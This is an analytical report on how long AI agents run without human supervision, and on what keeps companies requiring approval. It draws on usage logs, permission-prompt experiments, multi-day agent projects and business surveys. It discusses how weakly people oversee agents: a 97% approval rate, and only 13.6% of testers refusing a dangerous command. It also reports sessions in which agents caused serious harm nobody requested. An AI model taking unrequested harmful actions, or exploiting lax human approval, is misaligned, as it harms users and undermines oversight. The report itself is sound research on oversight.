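The right policy depends largely on what else can limit the damage. The billing company can cap each refund at what the customer paid, so it loses little by dropping approval of individual refunds. The retailer can't use a cap to prevent unfair rejections of job applicants, and the GDPR generally requires a real human decision on rejections anyway. It should therefore hold its agent's rejections until it knows that its recruiter can review them. A simple test would be to hide 20 strong applications among the proposed rejections and count how many the recruiter catches.

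## Usage records of how long agents run without a person

Unlike experiments, usage logs record how long people choose to leave an agent alone in ordinary work. In the most detailed published logs, from early 2026, most stretches of agent work lasted less than a minute, and about one in a thousand lasted longer than 45 minutes. A few projects have run agents for days or weeks, and people took part in nearly all of them, although no law required it.

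### How long agents work between human inputs

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions with the company's models. It measures the length of what Anthropic calls turns in the coding agent Claude Code. A turn starts when the agent begins working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user.

The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell slightly. A 24-hour run is 32 times as long as a 45-minute turn.

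These figures don't rule out multi-day runs. Out of a million turns, a thousand are longer than the 99.9th percentile, and a few of those could last for days. The data also cover only interactive sessions, so they may leave out agents that a company starts from a script overnight, which are the least likely to have anyone nearby. The data are also old. METR's best time horizon was about five hours at the time and is now 27 hours. If the longest turns had grown in proportion, the 99.9th percentile would be about four hours today, which is still far shorter than a multi-day run.

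Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. It compares the 42-minute turns of early 2026 with METR's five-hour horizon for Claude Opus 4.5, but warns that the two aren't directly comparable. METR's horizon is based on how long a task takes a person, and this difference could explain the whole gap, because an agent seven times as fast as a person would finish a five-hour task in about 43 minutes. A better argument is that turns lengthened smoothly instead of jumping with each new model, which suggests that trust and habit matter as well as capability. This inference is uncertain too, because the number of users was growing quickly and new users behave differently.

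If there is a gap, oversight law is an unlikely cause. People use Claude Code overwhelmingly for programming, which hardly any approval rule covers. The agent also seldom stopped to get approval, which accounted for only 11% of its stops. It more often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35%), gather test results or other diagnostic information (21%), clarify a vague request (13%), or ask for missing credentials or access (12%). It asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, so the jobs that could run for days are also the most likely to stop early and wait for a person.

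*The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, uses OpenAI's logs to report that active users of Codex, the company's agent, grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026. The share of individual users who submitted at least one task that would take a skilled person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold. More than 10% of users managed three or more agents at once at some point each week. People are clearly handing over bigger jobs, but these figures don't measure how long agents run without a person, because an eight-hour task may take an agent an hour and someone managing three agents is probably at their desk.

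Other usage figures cover how common agents have become but not how long they run alone. Anthropic reports that the share of GitHub projects with active coding agents has more than doubled since late 2025. It also reports that Claude Code users average 20 hours a week with the tool, which is less time than one unsupervised multi-day run takes.

A long run can also contain little work by the model. In *My AI coding agents spend most of their time waiting*, Blahunka (2026) timed a night in which agents built 11 features for a phone app. The job took 14.6 hours, but the model was working for 26% of that time, or a little under four hours. Much of the rest went on things like builds and tests. After some changes to the set-up, the next run produced twice as many features. A company with a deadline may do better to reduce the waiting than to seek permission for a longer run.

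### What people do with approval prompts

Until August 2026, Claude Code asked for approval of each action unless the user changed the settings. New users let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it 750 times did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every step to watching and intervening when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, and people who got poor results may have stopped using it before their 750th session.

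Newer figures in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) suggest that many people barely read permission prompts. Users approved 97% of the agent's requests to act. Most commands are harmless, so a high rate doesn't prove carelessness, but the same users rejected 39% of the plans that the agent showed them before starting. A plan gives people a real decision to make, unlike repeated requests to run a test.

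Many users had also turned off the prompts. In June 2026, 25% of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips all permission checks. Nearly half of the active users of the command-line version had written standing rules that approve some commands automatically, and many of those rules were broad enough to approve almost anything. The approval requirement was only a product default, and a legal one would be harder to switch off, but users would be just as impatient with it.

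Anthropic then tested how often people refuse dangerous commands when asked for permission. It paid 1,053 testers to work on a coding task, and partway through replaced one permission prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The second model in Anthropic's auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

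Hossain and colleagues' reviewers stopped 45% of harmful actions even with the plainest prompt, but half of the actions they saw were harmful. Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command among many ordinary ones. Anthropic's lower figure is consistent with people overlooking rare errors more often, though the studies also differ in other ways. Anthropic's testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, and Anthropic had an interest in the result because it wanted to replace the prompts. But the gap between 13.6% and 89% is too large for these limitations to reverse it.

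Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among these, 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto-mode sessions involved serious harm that the user hadn't asked for. This is weaker evidence, because users chose their own mode and the comparison excludes unflagged sessions.

Auto mode became the default for new sessions on individual and small-team plans on 14 August. It makes long runs easier but doesn't guarantee them, because Claude Code goes back to asking a person if the second model blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. The billing agent's weekend run of about 5,600 actions would reach the 20-block limit if that model blocked more than one action in 280, and the agent would then wait for the manager, as it would under an approval rule.

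Anthropic argues from its usage data that lawmakers shouldn't require people to approve every action an agent takes, since this would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The company sells agents and would gain if lawmakers agreed. The evidence supports its argument in programming, but less strongly in medicine or finance. Anthropic itself points out that software is unusually easy to supervise because people can test it before release.

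### How many actions involve a person, and how many are irreversible

For work beyond Claude Code, Anthropic looked at 998,481 tool calls made by its business customers' agents. A tool call is a single use of other software, such as reading a file or sending an email. A model classified each one:

| Measure | Share of tool calls |
|---|---|
| At least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions | 80% |
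| A person involved in some way | 73% |
| Irreversible, such as an email to a customer | 0.8% |

"Involved in some way" is a much looser standard than having to approve an action before it takes effect. The 73% is also an upper bound, because the classifier sometimes detected a person who wasn't there. So at least 27% of the calls had nobody involved, as far as Anthropic could tell, though a customer might still review the results later, outside the logs. A person was involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex, probably because approving a job with hundreds of steps is tedious. An approval rule based on difficulty would produce the opposite pattern.

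Rules that make agents wait for a person before irreversible actions could interrupt an agent often, even if only 0.8% of its actions are irreversible. An agent that takes 100 actions an hour would reach an irreversible one every 75 minutes on average. If it had to wait for a person each time and could not continue with other work, it would stop about 19 times in 24 hours. The share of irreversible actions also varies widely between jobs. The billing agent's 312 refunds and 312 emails make up about 11% of its roughly 5,600 actions, while an agent that only edits a test copy of a program may take no irreversible actions at all.

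### Projects that lasted days or weeks

In May 2026 Jarred Sumner used agents to translate Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig to Rust. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes about 50 automated workflows running over 11 days, with up to 64 agents at a time. The work cost around $165,000 at list prices, and Sumner estimates that three engineers would have needed a year to do it.

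Sumner supervised much of the work. Sumner first spent three hours discussing with the model how to translate typical patterns, then ran a trial on three of the 1,448 files. Two minutes into the full run, agents started undoing each other's work, and Sumner had the instructions changed. For most of the 11 days, Sumner read outputs, looked for bugs and corrected the process that produced them. Before merging the new code, Sumner checked that the tests were really running. The agents worked through the night, saving 306 changes between 2 and 3 a.m. on 6 May, so they probably ran alone for some hours. The port still caused 19 known regressions (things that had worked before and then broke), all of which the team has fixed.

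The formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem needed less human attention. In August, dozens of agents spent 11 days rewriting the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Anthropic says the only mathematical input from people was occasional high-level instructions from the researcher Tianyi Peng, such as asking the agents to finish a particular theorem soon. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, people also offered encouragement, but wrote no mathematics and no code except the one-line statement of the goal. It is unclear how long the agents ran between these messages. Some stretches may have exceeded 24 hours, but the run as a whole wasn't unsupervised.

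Capability and tooling were the obstacle to completing the proof. Earlier attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. The agents succeeded after Anthropic moved them to a platform that kept a shared map of what had and hadn't been proved.

The clearest candidate for an unsupervised multi-day run is a repeat of this proof. Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, reports that 1,000 agents reproduced it in 28.7 hours with no researcher steering them, though someone may have been watching. The agents started with a list of 60 statements to prove and 47 lemmas (smaller results) from the earlier proof. Each agent worked in an isolated environment without internet access, a classifier checked every command before it ran, and an automated monitor reviewed the team's actions.

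The repeat took about a ninth of the original's time, partly because it used a newer model and had a head start. Adding agents can shorten a job that divides into parts, so demand for runs of several days could fall even as people leave more work unsupervised. Because 1,000 agents can do a great deal in 23 hours, a limit on run length would then fail to cover much of what it was meant to control.

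The longest of these projects involved the most people. In *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), the company Axiom Math describes how it produced a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups, a proof of roughly 15,000 pages. Its engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of agents for 24 days. They resolved 34 noteworthy deviations from the published proof and consulted experts in the field. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues list 31 human contributors and publish the plan they gave the agents at the start.

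The approval rules for hiring, lending, trading and medicine did not apply to these projects, because translating a program or checking a proof does not involve making decisions about people. People took part because the work went better with them. Either Lean or Bun's test suite also checked each project's results automatically, which made it safer to leave the agents alone between interventions.

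These cases are not a representative sample. Anthropic owns Bun and, like Axiom, had reason to publicise what its agents could do, and companies rarely write about long runs that produce nothing. More ordinary examples are shorter. Anthropic says the self-driving company Nuro has research agents that work overnight and return code for people to review in the morning.

### Why software is ahead of finance and healthcare

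Software engineering accounted for nearly 50% of the tool calls that Anthropic examined, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent. Finance and healthcare have many more approval and control rules than software does, which may explain their smaller shares, but the shares alone don't establish this.

Counting tool calls exaggerates the difference between software and other fields. A coding agent that makes 5,600 calls to fix one program counts as much as an insurer's agent that handles 280 requests with 20 calls each. Software's share of agents, or of the value of their work, could be much lower than 50%.

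The low shares in other industries are a bigger problem for the regulatory explanation. Business intelligence, sales and e-commerce have few rules requiring a person's approval, yet each also accounted for only a few percent. Something besides oversight law must be keeping agent use low in those industries, and it may be doing the same in banking. The simplest possibility is that programmers built these tools and tried them on their own work first.

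There are several other explanations, and they make different predictions.

| If the main obstacle is... | One would expect... |
|---|---|
| Oversight rules | A sharp change at the legal line, such as insurers' agents approving requests alone but never denying them |
| Weaker performance | Use that rises with each better model, on both sides of the legal line |
| Poor access to data | More use where an organisation already keeps its records in one system |
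| Costlier errors | Agents left alone mainly with cheap, reversible tasks, even where no rule applies |
| Slow purchasing | Large organisations behind small ones in the same industry |

Agents do best where somebody can check their work by running it. Anthropic suggests that the effort of verifying work in law, medicine or finance could slow how fast trust in agents grows. A hospital's agent can't do much until it can read the patient records, which may be spread across several old systems. A wrong dose can kill someone, so a hospital would keep a clinician involved even if the law didn't require it.

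Anthropic's launch of auto mode is an example of slow purchasing. In August it left the feature off by default for large companies so that their administrators could review the change, and planned to turn it on within about a month. In late October it was still promising to email those administrators before turning it on. The delay affected large customers in all industries.

A company's industry can also be a misleading guide to which rules apply to its agents. Garner Health, a healthcare company, made auto mode the default for all 550 employees as part of standardising how it develops software. Sorting agents by the customer's industry would put this use under healthcare, although rules about prescribing or refusing treatment do not apply to it.

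### What logs can't show

Logs contain only runs that somebody started, so they can't be used to count the runs that a rule prevented. A bank's log will show no weekend runs if its compliance department forbids them, but also if nobody there wanted one. The bank could fill part of this gap by recording the runs its staff proposed and the reason for each refusal, but it would still miss runs that people never proposed because they expected a refusal.

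Researchers also can't tell from logs whether a silent user is watching. If an agent works for 40 minutes without a message from the user, the user may be following every step and finding nothing to correct, or may have left. Interruptions show only that users watch some of the time. Interruption counts also don't include work done in advance, such as the limits that the developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues set before a task.

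The opposite mistake is to understate how long agents ran without a person by counting messages from software as human input. In Blahunka's set-up, one agent managed the others, approved their plans and gave them their next jobs. A log that counted these messages as human input would show a series of short turns, even if everybody slept through the night. In the 28.7-hour proof, an automatic program sent the lead agent 19 reminders of the time remaining. Counting those as human messages would split the run into stretches of about an hour and a half.

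Anthropic has no reliable way to link the separate requests from a business customer's agent into sessions, so it can tell what the agent did in one step but not how long it had been running. Finding out how long agents run in a bank or hospital will require that institution's own records.

### A comparison that would isolate the effect of a rule

The cleanest test of whether a law limits unsupervised runs would compare the same agent doing the same task under different laws. Trading allows this comparison because the EU requires people to watch trading algorithms while they send orders, whereas the US accepts automatic limits. If a company uses the same agent in Frankfurt and New York, and only the New York office lets it trade overnight unwatched, the EU rule is probably limiting runs in Frankfurt. If the New York office also pays someone to watch, something other than the EU rule is preventing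 unsupervised runs.

The company should make the same comparison for agents that only research trading strategies, which the monitoring rule doesn't cover. If Frankfurt's managers supervise those agents more closely too, they may simply be more cautious.

When a rule changes in one place but not another, comparing the two places over time helps estimate the rule's effect. The UK loosened its limits on automated decisions in February 2026, while the EU kept Article 22 of the GDPR. Suppose retailers use the same recruitment agent in both places, and the share of its rejections sent without a person reading them rises from 5% to 25% in the UK and from 5% to 10% in the EU. The EU's 5-point rise is an estimate of how much the UK share would have risen anyway because of better agents and growing trust. Subtracting it from the UK's 20-point rise leaves 15 points as the estimated effect of the change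 in the law.

Comparing the UK with the EU only works if both would otherwise have changed at the same pace. The retailers' coding agents offer a partial check, because neither version of the rule applies to them. If people started leaving coding agents unsupervised more often in the UK but not in the EU, something besides the rule was changing in the UK. Retailers that keep a single policy for all of Europe would make the rule's effect look smaller than it is, since their UK branches would still be following the EU's version.

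The researchers would also need to record the longest stretch without human input separately from the share of rejections that no person reads. A recruitment agent can queue its rejections, so the UK's change might greatly increase the number of unread decisions but not make any run longer.

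## Surveys of what holds companies back

Logs can't show why a company never started a long run, but researchers can ask companies directly. EU companies that consider AI and decide against it most often cite a lack of skills, followed by unclear law. People who build agents already in use tend instead to say they restrict them because the agents aren't reliable enough. None of the surveys described here included questions about runs that last for days.

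### Companies that considered AI and held back

Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, surveys companies with at least ten employees. Those that have considered AI but don't use it choose their reasons from a list, and can choose several. BCCI, the Bulgarian Chamber of Commerce and Industry, took these results for the whole EU from Eurostat's database:

| Reason for not using AI | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
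| Lack of relevant expertise | 70.9% | 70.3% |
| Unclear legal consequences | 52.5% | 53.6% |
| Concerns about data protection and privacy | 48.8% | 52.7% |
| AI not useful for the company | 20.7% | 17.8% |

BCCI warns that these are shares of the companies that considered AI, not of all companies. Shares of all companies would be much smaller. Eurostat's *The use of artificial intelligence (AI) technologies in the European Union* (2026) reports that 20% of companies used AI in 2025. If another 10% had considered it but held back, and the remaining 70% had never considered it, the companies worried about unclear law would make up only about 5% of the total. Euronews (2026) gives figures of roughly that size, apparently because it counts all companies. For example, 5.67% of companies with 50 to 249 employees named cost as an obstacle.

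If the answers are taken at face value, clearer law alone would have removed every obstacle for fewer than three in ten of the companies that held back. Of these companies, 70.3% named a lack of expertise, so at most 29.7% can have named unclear law without also naming expertise, and some of those will have had privacy concerns too.

A company that says the law is unclear also doesn't necessarily mean that the law forbids its plans. It might be content with a clear rule, even a fairly strict one. The surveys offer no obvious answer for a company that knows exactly what an approval rule requires and drops its plans because of it.

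In Germany, 28% of companies named cost as a reason against using AI in 2024. Unclear legal implications were named by 58% of companies with 10 to 49 employees and by the same share of those with 250 or more, according to *Reasons against the use of artificial intelligence technologies, by employment size class* (2025), a table from Destatis, the national statistical office. Large companies usually have lawyers, so the uncertainty probably doesn't come only from failing to read the rules.

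In the UK, law seems to matter less. In June 2026 the Office for National Statistics asked companies whether anything had prevented or delayed their adoption of AI in the previous three months. Of those with at least ten employees, 41% reported no barrier. About 18% of companies with 100 to 249 employees named a lack of expertise, and between 7% and 14% of companies, depending on size, named cost. Companies named regulatory issues less often.

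The EU and UK survey questions are too different to show that the AI Act explains the difference in results. Eurostat asked only companies that had held back from using AI, while the ONS also asked companies that already use it. The ONS survey also leaves out finance and public health care, where many of the rules that require a person to be involved apply. Only 26.7% of the companies the ONS approached responded.

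*AI Adoption Research*, an earlier survey commissioned by the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, measured both how often companies name a barrier to using AI and how serious they think it is. Interviewers telephoned 3,500 businesses between February and May 2025. The businesses most often said that they had no need for AI or lacked the skills. Among those that named unclear regulation, 72% called it a significant barrier, close to the 76% for cost and 80% for ethical concerns. Unclear regulation therefore seems to be a serious problem for the companies that have it, but the 72% doesn't show that it is a problem for most British businesses.

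DSIT also found that agents were the hardest type of AI to implement, with 32% of businesses reporting significant barriers, compared with 18% for tools that generate text. Those shares cover barriers of every kind, so they don't show that agents are harder to implement because of the law.

### Companies that use agents but restrict them

The best official evidence on restricted agents comes from British finance. The Bank of England and the FCA published their fourth survey of the industry's use of AI, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), on 26 October. Of the 196 firms that responded, 105 answered the detailed questions about agents. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) gives the results, in which a firm can appear on more than one line:

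| What the firm's agents do | Share of the 105 firms |
|---|---|
| Support people's decisions | 80% |
| Carry out actions within predefined rules | 46% |
| Act alone, but need a person's approval for certain actions | 22% |
| Start and carry out actions with limited real-time human involvement | 2% |

The last line amounts to about two firms. It is a poor measure of how many firms could run an agent unsupervised for days, because the survey measured how much freedom firms give their agents, not how long they leave them alone. An agent that follows predefined rules might also work all weekend without anyone looking, and so might one that queues the few actions needing approval.

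At most 9% of the firms expected to use agents within a year to execute trades, start payments or approve outcomes for customers. Financial rules affect all of these activities, so the low figure is consistent with regulation holding agents back. But coding agents are among the types these firms use most, and hardly any approval rules cover coding. If rules were the main limit, more than two firms should have been willing to give a coding agent broad autonomy.

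Large American firms are cautious too. 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Financial Times report, lists JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater among the institutions that don't let AI decide trades. US law accepts hard limits in place of a person's approval, so an approval rule is unlikely to be the reason.

The British regulators asked firms what holds them back from using AI supplied by other companies. Information security and operational resilience were major constraints for 40%, and 34% cited how little they could see of the supplier's system. These answers cover all kinds of AI, not only agents.

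*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025), an academic paper, is the most useful study of the reasons behind limits on agents. It surveyed people who build agents and interviewed 20 teams between April and November 2025. Its main results cover 86 systems in use or in a pilot. In 68% of these, the agent took at most ten steps before a person intervened. At one stop every ten actions, the billing agent would stop about 560 times in its weekend of 5,600 actions. At five minutes each, the stops would take the manager about 47 hours, too long for the run to be worth starting.

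The builders named reliability as their biggest challenge, ahead of compliance and governance. Pan and colleagues conclude that teams deliberately give up some of what an agent could do to keep it controllable. 66% of the systems could take minutes or longer to respond, and some of the teams interviewed ran work in overnight batches, so a need for quick responses doesn't explain why runs were kept short. Regulated industries were well represented, with 44% of the agents used in finance and banking, nearly as many as in technology (48%).

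This ranking deserves only limited weight. Pan and colleagues found their respondents mainly through agent events and professional networks, and surveyed engineers, who deal with reliability every day but rarely with liability. The 86 systems would not include an agent that the legal department stopped before its pilot. The answers are also at least a year old, and METR's time horizons have grown about tenfold since the fieldwork ended. If reliability was the main obstacle in 2025, it should be a smaller one now, and legal obstacles may rank higher.

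Two smaller studies from 2026 suggest that people still want to check agents' work when no law requires it. *Agentic AI in Industry* (2026) looked at software development in twelve companies. In four of them, experiments with agents were clearly ahead of daily use. Human evaluation remained the check that companies trusted, and it was also a bottleneck. One participant thought it unfair to compare agents with developers, since agents don't have all the information. A change in the law wouldn't fix that, but better access to a company's documents would help.

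*From Obligation to Specification* (2026) surveyed people who turn the EU AI Act's requirements into software specifications. Of the respondents, 80% would let an agent draft and structure those specifications, and 67% would let it write test cases. But they wanted a person to approve the results, which the Act doesn't require for draft specifications.

### Surveys paid for by sellers

Company-sponsored surveys cover agents more directly, but sponsors tend to find problems that their own products address. IBM, which sells AI governance software, surveyed 1,667 senior executives with Oxford Economics between April and June 2026. According to EconoTimes' *IBM Survey Finds Few AI Executives Control Investment Decisions*, 75% said that governance, risk or compliance had delayed AI-driven action.

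That is the highest figure in these surveys for anything resembling law, but it is easy to misuse. It combines legal duties with the company's own policies, and it may count delays as short as an afternoon. Many respondents were also responsible for AI governance, so they were partly describing their own work.

Denodo, which sells data-management software, got a different answer. In its survey of 850 executives, 67% of organisations struggled with data security and access controls (Martin, 2026, *Most organisations face data trust barrier to AI, Denodo study finds*). Both findings may well be accurate, but neither shows which obstacle is larger.

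Surveys also differ widely on how much autonomy agents already have. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry nonprofit, reported in June that 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and that 93% of those firms gave them autonomy, according to CIO Dive. That is about 58% of all firms surveyed, compared with 2% in the British regulators' survey. Much of the gap disappears if "autonomy" includes acting within predefined rules, which 46% of the British firms allow. Alexander and Xiao (2026), in *An agentic bank?*, advise skepticism about banks' claims of AI adoption, partly because there is no clear definition.

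Most bank executives in one survey expect AI to make more decisions on its own. In EconoTimes' *63% of Bank Executives Would Trade AI Transparency for Performance*, 10% of 300 executives said their banks already let AI make credit or risk decisions autonomously, and 76% expected this to happen at scale within five years. SAS and Microsoft, which both sell AI to banks, paid for the survey. The answers don't show whether the executives expect the rules to change or think the present rules don't prevent such decisions.

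### When "compliance" means distrust

A manager who doesn't trust an agent may find it easier to say that compliance won't allow it, because that ends the discussion and the manager doesn't have to explain what they think the agent would get wrong. Conversely, an engineer may cite reliability when they are really worried about who will be blamed if the agent fails.

Unreliable output and liability are hard to separate as reasons, even for an honest respondent. Unreliable output raises the chance of harm, and liability raises the company's loss when harm occurs, so both make human review more worthwhile. A company whose agent fails once in a thousand actions, and which could owe $20,000 for each failure, could truthfully give either reason.

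"Human in the loop" is also ambiguous. One company may use it to mean that a person approves every payment, and another that someone reads a sample of the log each week. The second company might run its agent for days between checks. When DSIT asked companies how much human oversight they applied to AI's outputs or decisions, 84% reported at least some input or checking and 67% reported significant checking, but the checking could happen before or after the output was used.

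Better questions would be about one particular job. A researcher could ask a company what the longest task it recently considered giving to an agent was, how long the agent would have worked alone, and what stopped the company from trying. The researcher could then ask whether the company would start the run tomorrow if the law no longer required a person's approval but the agent and the liability for mistakes stayed the same. A company that says no would be saying that the approval rule isn't what holds it back, even if it ticked that rule on the list.

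### Where the answers match behaviour

The builders' survey answers are fairly consistent with the usage logs. Agents that stop within ten steps would produce the short stretches of work that Anthropic recorded. In both the survey and the logs, most stops were not legally required.

Most businesses told DSIT that they check AI's output significantly, but Claude Code's users approved 97% of its requests and often turned off the approval prompts. The two groups are different, and most of DSIT's businesses were using AI to write text. Still, DSIT interviewed the person responsible for each company's technology, who may not know how carefully other employees read what they approve.

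Legal worries also haven't prevented rapid adoption. The share of EU companies using AI rose from 8.1% in 2023 to 20% in 2025. In Britain, *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, 2026) repeated the DSIT survey with 3,503 interviews between January and April. *Nearly half of real estate businesses now use AI, government survey finds* (Ingham, 2026) reports that use had doubled in a year, from 16% to 32%. The share of companies naming unclear law in Eurostat's survey rose slightly while adoption grew, possibly only because less worried companies had adopted AI and left the group Eurostat asks. Most of this growth is in ordinary AI tools, so it can't show that companies would be as comfortable leaving an agent unsupervised for a weekend.

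Of the British financial firms that completed the full survey, 94% had company-wide policies, principles or standards for AI, but only around half reported monitoring their systems continuously or reviewing them periodically. A firm that doesn't monitor its agents would have trouble showing the FCA that it controls them, so it has a reason to keep a person approving actions. For such a firm, the lack of monitoring prevents long unsupervised runs, even if its managers would blame regulation when surveyed.
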